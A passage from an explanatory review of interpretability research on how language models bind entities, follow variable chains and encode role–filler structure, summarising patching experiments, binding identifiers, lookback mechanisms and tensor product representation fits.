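The tasks share this arrangement but not all of the heads. Scores for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.42 between the ABA/ABB task and letter strings, and scores for symbol abstraction heads had a correlation of only 0.20. Scores for retrieval heads had a slightly negative correlation between verbal analogies and the ABA/ABB task. Symbolic induction scores for the two kinds of verbal analogy, synonyms and antonyms, had a correlation of −0.63, so the heads that helped with one tended not to help with the other. A general-purpose symbol system would presumably use much of the same machinery for both. It is also unclear what the roles would be in a verbal analogy, where "antonym" is a relation between two words, so "function-vector heads" seems a more natural name there.

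*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) is an independent replication in three smaller models. Wessel found the three stages after a single example, even in Gemma 2 2B, which got only 17 per cent of ABA prompts right with one example. More examples mostly strengthened the effects of the same heads. In Gemma, the scores of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten.

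Wessel also tested directly whether the signal depends on the tokens. She took the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one. The donor either shared tokens with the target or had the same pattern in completely different tokens. Accuracy on ABA prompts, in per cent, was:

| Model | No patch | Donor with shared tokens | Donor with different tokens |
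|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

Changing the donor's tokens made no difference in Llama. In Gemma about two-thirds of the improvement remained after the change, and in Qwen about half, so the heads in those models also carry some token-specific information. The replication gives less support to the first stage. Patching only the symbol abstraction heads had a clear effect in Llama but raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA prompts only from 16.5 to 19.5 per cent.

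In Gemma, Wessel also built a function vector for each pattern, multiplied it by 25 and added it to prompts with no examples. This raised accuracy on ABA prompts from 1 to 86 per cent, whereas the vector at its original size raised it only to 2 per cent. With the scaled vector, accuracy fell to 65 per cent when she disabled the symbolic induction heads, and to 13 per cent when she disabled the retrieval heads instead. On ABB prompts, disabling the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can replace much of what those heads contribute, but the model still needs retrieval heads to turn it into a token. The vector is an imperfect substitute for the symbolic induction heads because it combined the outputs of 29 heads, only seven of which were of that type.

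The later stages may not always take this form. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found symbol abstraction heads in small transformers trained from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, but a rotation of the residual stream performed the functions of the other two types of head.

Something like the retrieval stage also exists in models that process images. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of several coloured shapes, with captions that described all but one. The model had to describe the remaining shape. Some heads first worked out where the missing object was, and heads in later layers then used that location to retrieve its colour and shape. In a related task, the model had to name the colour of a given shape. When the researchers swapped the location codes of two objects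 in the keys of the later layers, the model named the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. The same swap in earlier layers had far less effect. The paper also attributes some of the model's errors in pairing colours with shapes to failures in these location codes. A location works as a pointer here because it is independent of what the object looks like. But the picture already supplies the location, whereas Llama has to derive its roles by comparing tokens, so these experiments support retrieval by pointer more than symbol abstraction.

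## Binding values to names and following chains of variables

To work out where Bob lives from "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", a model has to represent which city goes with which person, as well as which people and cities the text mentions. The pairing can be different in every text, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to build it in the residual stream as it processes the text. The retrieval heads in Llama 3 rely on the same ability, because they can fetch "ks" only if the model has already linked it to role A.

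### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model tags each person and the matching city with the same abstract identifier. Alice and Paris get identifier 0, and Bob and Rome get identifier 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the city whose identifier matches his. The tagging itself would be simple addition:

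Alice: f(Alice) + p₀, Paris: g(Paris) + c₀

Bob: f(Bob) + p₁, Rome: g(Rome) + c₁

Here f and g give the vectors for the person and the city themselves. The tags p₁ and c₁ can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.

Addition loses track of roles when a whole sentence goes into one vector, but it can work here because a transformer keeps a separate vector at every token, so Rome's tag stays with Rome. (Tensor product binding, which multiplies fillers by roles, can pack several pairs into a single vector.)

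Researchers can't read the tags off directly, but they can estimate the differences between them. Take the average vector for a city in the second pair and subtract the average for a city in the first pair. The cities themselves cancel out, which leaves c₁ − c₀. Adding this difference to Paris and subtracting it from Rome gives

g(Paris) + c₁ and g(Rome) + c₀

so the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA 30B with a slightly harder task, in which the text named countries and the model had to answer with their capitals. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, was:

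| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original matches, and the model's accuracy recovered, which would be hard to explain if the edits had just damaged the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

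One test with LLaMA 65B added facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour someone liked. Swapping the tags reduced accuracy from about 76 to 26 per cent, so the model seems to have used the new pairing to work out the colour.

The tags also work across tasks to some extent. With three pairs of people and countries, the model got 88 per cent right using tags estimated from the same task, 80 per cent using tags from sentences about people and their favourite foods, and 71 per cent using tags from sentences about coloured shapes. Chance was 33 per cent. A tag therefore seems to carry little information about the items it links, which is desirable in a binding.

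In other ways the tags are less like symbols. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by mixing existing ones in various proportions, and the mixtures worked as long as the tags of the two pairs were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, the model could only guess, whereas a computer can distinguish two addresses however close their numbers are.

Models don't use this method for everything. In a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model had to link each letter to an answer option. Patching showed that it stored each letter together with its option at the option's last tokens, without a separate identifier to link them. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It resembles the "John-as-subject" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, though the model constructs the combination for the particular prompt.

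### Counting the pairs

The identifier mostly encodes the order in which entities are mentioned. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B texts that placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They then asked the model what one of the boxes contained. In the middle layers, the vectors for the box labels were arranged along a single direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

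Editing the vector along this direction changed the answer. One text listed seven objects in the order coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about Box Z, which held the coffee. When Dai and colleagues moved the vector in six equal steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating "map" and skipping "coat". They explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so an equal step can stay within one range or jump over the next, whereas a program that adds one to an address always gets the next address.

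This direction records the order in which items are mentioned, not their position in the text. Putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list shifts every later token, but it had almost no effect on the values along the direction. The direction also ranked items when the text said only that the coffee and Box Z were "scattered around", so it records order whether or not two things belong together. The model seems to use matching order as a proxy for the relation between them.

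This is compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's findings. When they changed the model's position information so that two people, or two countries, appeared to have traded places, the pairings barely changed. They did this after the model had assigned the tags, so the model could still have assigned them by order.

One number per pair is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, finding a city requires both the person and the relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found two main directions in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B that together arrange the cities in a grid, one for the person's place in the order and one for the relation's.

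The model had to complete prompts like "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to", where the right answer is "Austin". Shifting the vector for "Phoenix" one step along the relation direction should make the model answer "Berlin" instead. Such edits lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Disturbing the vectors within the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while the same disturbance in random directions had little effect. This representation is close to an address with two parts that vary independently, though both parts still depend on order of appearance.

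### Three ways to find a partner

Counting works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 pairs and found that models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families also use two other methods. Suppose the text includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. The positional mechanism, which is the counting method, finds the pair by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains "Tim". The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer, "tea", that the model retrieved earlier in its computation.

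A pointer to the answer is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?". A model reads from left to right, so its vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and a search for a name that goes with "tea" would fail. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and then use to fetch the name.

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which each one would lead to a different answer:

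Target: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

Donor: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last token of the donor, from the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the target. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

| Content of the patched vector | Answer |
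|---|---|
| "the second pair" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| nothing the model uses | tea |

"Pie" is also the donor's answer, so the model might have already retrieved it before the patch. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor's answer to "cod", which did not appear in the target. The patched model did not output "cod". This is what one would expect if the vector contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched the next layer instead, the model output "cod", so it had retrieved the word itself by that layer.

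The mixture depends on where the pair is in the list. With 20 groups of entities, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that position picked out, so the positional signal was blurred but still present. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed sharp. Apart from position, the model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first.

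Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a small statistical model. If the mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, the score for group i is

score(i) = w·N(i; p, σ²) + [L if i = l] + [R if i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is largest when p is near the middle of the list. L and R also vary with the group's place in the list. The researchers fitted these quantities to Gemma's average response to 150 patches for each combination of p, l and r, then tested the fitted model on held-out combinations. It scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. A model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50). Replacing the bell curve in the full model with an exact pointer lowered its score to 0.85.

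The high score is good evidence that these three signals are the main ones on lists of this type. But the score measures how well the formula predicts average responses to patching, which is easier than predicting each answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the pairs. As the text grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more blurred, especially in the first half. They suggest this may help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

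The mixture also depends on how a model represents position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some newer hybrid models vary these rotations between layers or leave them out of certain layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models. Position was the largest of the three signals in all 13 models that use standard rotary embeddings throughout, and in none of the nine hybrids. Its share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 per cent in Gemma 4 2B.

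These models also differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models trained the same way but designed differently. Restricting half the layers to nearby text made little consistent difference, but also removing the rotations from the layers that see the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval, from 0.30 to 0.14. The model without the rotations was better at finding several items in a long text but worse at telling similar entries apart. The proportions of the three mechanisms therefore aren't fixed, and an ordinary engineering choice can change them.

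### Lookbacks in stories about belief

The questions in the experiments above need only one lookup, but others need several in a row. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model has to say what Carla believes one of the containers holds. The right answer is "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle.

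Prakash and colleagues describe the model's method as a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model will need the payload. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload. An induction head also matches a query to a stored record, but its query comes from the current token rather than from a second copy of a shared reference.

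Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. The model first uses "second character" and "second object" to identify the relevant drink as the second one mentioned. It then uses that result as the pointer for another lookback, which fetches the word "coffee".

The most telling experiment used a donor story that reversed the order of the characters and changed their drinks. Carla now came first and filled her cup with tea. The researchers patched the vector at the last token from this story into the original one. In Llama 3 70B, patching any layer after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was not the correct answer for either story. The patched vector must have encoded a pointer, something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.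 The model therefore seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

Other patches traced the earlier steps. The order of the characters and objects mattered at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the tokens for the drinks in layers 33 to 38. If the story includes a statement that Bob can see Carla, the model seems to use another lookback to add what Carla did to what Bob knows. The evidence for this step is less complete, and because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookback fetches.

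The "beer" result is some of the clearest evidence for dereferencing in a large language model, but the stories are very simple. The reference only has to distinguish first from second, and order becomes an unreliable signal in the middle of longer lists. The researchers also analysed only stories the model had answered correctly.

### A transformer trained to follow variables

A variable in a program can refer to another variable, which a list of people and cities never requires. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs made of such references. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line that asked for the value of one variable. A shortened version might be:

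b = 8

k = 3

q = b

m = k

z = q

#z:

The answer is 8, because z refers to q, q refers to b, and b is 8. The researchers call this a three-hop program, since getting from z to a number takes three assignments. The lines for k and m are distractors. Equal numbers of programs needed one, two, three and four hops. Some distractor chains branched off from the answer's chain, and the program generator produced long chains more often, so the model couldn't succeed just by picking the number at the end of the longest one.

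The model had 12 layers of eight heads and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained only on 450,000 programs. It was more than 99.9 per cent accurate on new programs. In another run, Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers out of training, and the model did about as well on those combinations.

The improvement came in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit and got about 12 per cent right. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as the model learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. Between about 34,000 and 105,000 steps, accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent on chains of every length. Five more runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

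To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched vectors from the altered program into the original. If patching a position made the model give the new number, that position carried the value at that layer. In a program with the chain above, the value passed through these tokens:

- the 8 in "b = 8"
- the b in "q = b"
- the q in "z = q"
- the z in the final line
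- the colon after it, where the model gives its answer

Most of this movement took place in the second half of the network. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) was the main head for the first hop, with a smaller contribution from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 were the main heads for the next two hops, and three heads in layer 11 moved the result to the colon. Head 8.3 took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model reuses an operation rather than learning a separate one for each step.

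For this kind of lookup, the model must represent each line's variable name separately from its value, so that it can match the name on later lines and retrieve the value. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors on the right-hand side of the assignments, as they enter layer 6. They found 10 directions that predicted the number and another 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08 per cent of the time. These high rates for such narrow edits support separate codes for variable and value, although fully separate storage would give 100 per cent.

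The trained model still uses the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer is on the first line, the model copies that number to the final colon just after layer 1. Patching the colon at this early stage still changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of these programs. When the answer is elsewhere, the later layers override the shortcut.

The two methods generalise very differently. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs much shorter or longer than those in training. The model failed on these programs because it used the shortcut instead of the general method, which could presumably have handled them, and this weakness had gone unnoticed because accuracy on the usual test programs was high.

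The tracing does not fully explain how the model solves four-hop programs. The signal disappeared after the second line of the chain, although the model still answered correctly. The value may travel by several routes at once, in which case patching one position would not be enough to change the answer.

### How far this is memory

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as addressable memory. The description fits the way these models read better than the way they store. A vector at one token can specify what to fetch from another, and researchers can change the specification without changing the contents, as they did with "beer" and with the swapped variable names. (The swap is not proof of attention-based lookup, since Li and Webb got the same kind of result in networks without attention.)

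A full memory would also hold the value of every variable. Wu and colleagues tested for this by training linear probes on the vectors at the end of each line. The best probe found only about 31 per cent of the variables' values and got the whole program state right about 9 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings needed to answer the question. But the question comes last, and a transformer's vectors for earlier lines can't depend on later ones. The vectors at "z = q" are therefore the same whether the question is about z or m, so the model must pass values along the distractor chains in the same way. A better explanation of the probe results is that the values are spread across the lines, with no single vector containing them all.

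A transformer can't overwrite a stored value, because earlier vectors can't change. It could write the new value next to the sentence that announces a change, but it doesn't seem to. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap them. When asked about Box R, Gemma 2 9B fetched "sock" from its original mention. The swap acted as a redirection from R to S, which the model applied mostly when it had to answer.

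Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of the same size. Changing where one group of these heads attended raised the logit for "rabbit" by 6.79. A control patch, from a text with different objects but the same boxes to look up, raised the logit for the new object by only 0.26. This group therefore selects a location and doesn't carry the object.

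*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a similar result for colours. When a text gave two things different colours, probes at one thing's token could read the other thing's colours almost as well as its own. The small advantage for its own colours disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model retrieves a binding from the source when using it, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot.

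Capacity is another difference. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave open models lists of names with assigned tasks and measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. It stayed between 3 and 6 in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 in the smallest model to 24 in the 3-billion-parameter one, then fell to 16 in the next size up. These models are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest ones. In the 12 models measured in more detail, recall declined gradually as pairs were added, as one would expect if similar tags interfere with each other, whereas a memory with a fixed number of slots would work perfectly until it was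 full.

A transformer also has to follow a chain of variables within a fixed number of layers, whereas an ordinary program can repeat one instruction until it reaches a number. The model of Wu and colleagues remained accurate on programs with up to 13 hops when the answer was not on the first two lines, although its training programs had at most four. If each hop took one layer, the model could manage at most 12 hops, and fewer in practice because the process starts around layer 6.

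Part of the explanation may be that these programs were easier than they sound. If they had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain left only three lines for anything else, so at most four numbers could be the answer. The model may also have taken several hops at once. Suppose every line replaces the variable on its right with whatever that variable's own line currently holds, and all lines do this together:

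| Line | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | q | b | 8 |
| q | b | c | 8 |
| b | c | 8 | 8 |
| c | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each round doubles the distance covered, so r rounds can resolve 2ʳ hops, and four rounds are enough for 13. Wu and colleagues traced only chains of up to four hops, and their results don't show whether the model uses doubling. Doubling would let a network follow much longer chains, but a fixed number of layers would still limit their length. A language model can get past this limit by writing intermediate results into its text, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers.

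## Role–filler structure in vector representations

In the binding experiments, each person and each city had its own vector, and a tag added to each vector showed which ones belonged together. Other vectors must hold several items at once. The vector at a sentence's full stop, for example, can contain most of the preceding words, along with which noun was the subject and which the object. In the late 1980s Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which keep these pairs of nouns and roles distinct within a single vector. Recent experiments suggest that trained networks learn something close to this without being designed to.

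### Multiplying fillers by roles

Suppose the vector for *cats* is (2, 1) and the vector for *dogs* is (0, 3). If we leave out the verb and add the two vectors, we get (2, 4) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

A tensor product representation gives each role a vector too, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. The result is a matrix with one row for each entry of the filler and one column for each entry of the role. With semicolons between the rows, the two bindings in "cats chase dogs" are

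cats ⊗ subject = [2 0; 1 0]

dogs ⊗ object = [0 0; 0 3]

and their sum is the code for the sentence:

cats chase dogs = [2 0; 1 3]

In the reversed sentence the bindings are [0 0; 3 0] for *dogs* as subject and [0 2; 0 1] for *cats* as object, which gives a different code:

dogs chase cats = [0 2; 3 1]

Recovering a filler from the code is called unbinding. Multiplying the matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector recovers the subject. Here (1, 0) is such a vector, and multiplying by it gives the first column, which is (2, 1), or *cats*, in the first sentence and (0, 3), or *dogs*, in the second.

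With these role vectors, the matrix just stores the two nouns side by side, but the method also works with others. If the subject is (1, 1) and the object is (1, −1), the code for "cats chase dogs" becomes [2 2; 4 −2], and neither noun appears as a column. Multiplying by (½, ½) still returns (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Exact recovery requires only that the role vectors be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the subject and object had the same vector, the code would lose word order again.

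*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) treats roles as variables and fillers as their values. On that reading, the matrix is a set of bindings and unbinding is a form of dereferencing. The code also avoids the need for a separate vector for each combination, such as "John-as-subject". A network with 50,000 words and 1,000 roles could build every combination from 51,000 vectors instead of needing 50 million.

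### Fitting the equation to a network

A network stores its information in vectors rather than matrices, and nothing forces it to arrange the numbers as neatly as in the example. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for a looser version of the code:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors. The linear map W transforms the summed matrix, flattened into a vector, to match the network's vectors, and b is a fixed offset.

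In the DISCOVER method (short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), the researcher proposes a set of roles and assigns each item in the input to one of them. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the vectors in the network under study. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's vectors with the equation's and measures how often the network still produces the right output.

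This is a harder test than probing, because DISCOVER has to rebuild the vector well enough for the rest of the network to work with it. The equation is also quite restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, it implies that

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

and likewise for any other letters. Networks are free to violate this, so a good fit is informative.

### Lists of letters

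McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave it by alternating letters from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). They used multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, standard transformers and "bottleneck" transformers, in which the part that produces the output has access only to the vector at the first position. The bottleneck forces the transformer to combine several letters in one vector, which a standard transformer may never need to do because it can keep each letter at its own position.

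All of these networks learned their tasks almost perfectly. The researchers then fitted each one using five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z:

| Roles | Q | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Right to left | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st, and 3rd from end | 2nd, and 2nd from end | 3rd, and last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and end |
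| Bag of words | present | present | present |

Bidirectional roles worked well for every combination of network and task. The lowest average accuracy after the substitution was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, and all the others were above 0.99. The bag of words, which ignores order, failed on all three tasks but did reasonably well on networks trained to alphabetize letters, where the original order doesn't matter. The neighbour scheme was always worse than the bidirectional one although it had 729 roles instead of 21, so having more adjustable values doesn't explain the good fits.

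A good fit shows that the equation captures the information the network needs, but the network may store less than the equation contains. For example, bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that only counted positions from the left.

The method dates from work on recurrent networks. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted such representations to networks that had learned to reproduce digit sequences. For a network that read from left to right, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy above 0.99, left-to-right roles 0.87 and right-to-left roles 0.11. Networks that combined digits along a tree fitted well only when the roles were positions in the tree. No set of roles worked for networks that read in both directions, but these networks got only 83 per cent of sequences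 right and may not have had a reliable code to find. Results for ordinary sentences were much weaker. In four sentence encoders of the time, a bag of words did nearly as well as structured roles on most measures.

The main weakness of the method is that the researcher has to guess the roles, and a wrong guess gives much the same result as a network with no structure. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, addressed this by training a second network to choose the roles. They studied a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (turn left, turn left, jump) with 98 per cent accuracy. Their best hand-designed set of roles preserved only 44 per cent accuracy, while the learned roles preserved 94.83 per cent. When they required each word to have exactly one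 role, accuracy was still 92.44 per cent. The network therefore had a role–filler structure that the researchers had not thought of.

McCoy and colleagues went back to choosing roles by hand for their 2026 experiments. They were studying how networks represent structure, so they wanted tasks where they could be fairly sure which structure to expect. Choosing roles by hand makes the fits easier to interpret but limits the method to inputs that someone already knows how to analyse.

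### What a full stop contains

The next experiments used seven open-weight language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. The models read lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with structures such as passives and relative clauses. McCoy and colleagues examined the vector at the final full stop, the first position where a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence.

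To find out what this vector contained, the researchers trained separate decoders, which were small transformers, to write out the preceding text from the vector alone. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence exactly, and typically more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. The researchers then fitted the equation and gave the vectors it produced to the same decoders. With the roles subject, verb and object, accuracy on simple sentences remained perfect. On lists, vectors built with bidirectional roles were decoded about as accurately as the models' own.

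For complex sentences, the researchers compared bidirectional roles, which are based on linear order, with syntactic ones, such as "adjective modifying the object". Linear order fitted substantially better. They suspected that this was because the decoders had to write the sentence from left to right, so they trained new decoders to produce its grammatical structure instead, but linear order still fitted better. The vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly the words in sequence, although the vectors at other tokens may contain more syntax.

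The decoders were also more accurate on complex sentences when given the fitted vectors than when given the model's own vectors, on which they had been trained. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy was 0.96 with the fitted vectors and 0.71 with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues propose that the model's vectors follow the role–filler code only approximately, while the fitted vectors follow it without the noise. They take this as a sign that the networks are approximately symbolic.

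The 0.96 shows that the decoders had learned to rely on a structure very close to the equation's, which they could have learned only from the model's vectors. It doesn't mean that the full stop contains enough information to reconstruct 96 per cent of the sentences, because the comparison gives the equation an advantage. The equation starts from a complete list of the words and their positions, so every word enters its code at full strength, whereas some words may be weakly represented or missing in the model's own vector.

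### Replacing a language model's input

A decoder trained afterwards can't show whether the language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20b does, using six tasks: evaluating expressions such as "7 + -6 * 3", drawing a conclusion from two premises, predicting the output of a short Python program, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The model got 76 per cent of the logic problems right, 94 per cent of the passives, and more than 96 per cent on each of the other tasks.

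This time the researchers replaced the vectors for the entire input at every layer, leaving only the fixed parts of the prompt, so the model had to generate its answer from the equation's vectors. With the best set of roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic.

These roles assume that each token's vector contains the token itself and everything before it. Each role specifies both an item's position in the structure and the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". Fits were worse when each vector could hold only its own token, so the model's vectors appear to combine several items. On the three language tasks, roles based on linear order worked almost as well as syntactic ones.

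The roles are much more specific than "subject" and "object". The Python task used 3,771 of them, many tied to a particular place in the program template, such as the third token of the second function. A symbol system would normally use far fewer, more general roles. The number may be so large partly because the researchers did not try to find the smallest set that works.

The equation also sums a separate contribution from each token, so it has no term that depends on two numbers together, such as the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS could still multiply after the replacement, so presumably it multiplies only when it begins its answer, or can redo the multiplication then.

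### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of role–filler pairs, a researcher can change one pair and leave the rest alone. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique under the name constituent surgery. To replace a filler, the edit is

E′ = E − W(old filler ⊗ role) + W(new filler ⊗ role)

The edit leaves the offset b unchanged and, unlike activation patching, needs no run on a second input. In the small letter networks, the edits almost always changed the output as intended.

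GPT-OSS needs more extensive edits because later tokens also store the item. McCoy and colleagues changed every vector that should contain it, at every layer. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an expression | 0.978 |
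| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Change which variable the function receives | 0.96 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

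Changing the 3 in "-2 + 3 * -4" to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. To move an adjective, the researchers kept the filler and changed its role. After this edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Most of the edits in the table did better than the overall average, so some of the others must have been much less reliable.

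Editing only the vectors at the word itself worked almost as well for replacing fillers, but much less well for changing roles. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at that word, while information about its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow.

Moving an adjective changes both its grammatical role and its place in the word order, and a model could respond to either. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of edits like these, shown by their intended outputs:

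- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both cases "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. For this type of pair, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was sometimes weaker with relative clauses, where in the worst case the wrong edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time and the right ones 98 and 100 per cent. The model therefore uses grammatical structure on these tasks and, to some extent, word order.

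### Pairs missing from the fit

The network could still be storing a table of fixed pairs. With enough dimensions, the equation can assign unrelated codes to *cats* as subject and *cats* as object, so it would also fit a network that stores "cats-as-subject" as a single unit. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, out of the data used to fit the equation. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the equation should predict the code for C in third place from C in other places and other letters in third place.

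They compared the results with the best that anyone could do if the network stored pairs as fixed units. Suppose three letters in a list appear in positions that are missing from the fitting data. The familiar letters can go in the right places, which leaves three letters and three gaps. A random arrangement is right one time in six. With n missing pairs the chance is

1/n!

which falls from 1/2 for two pairs to 1/24 for four.

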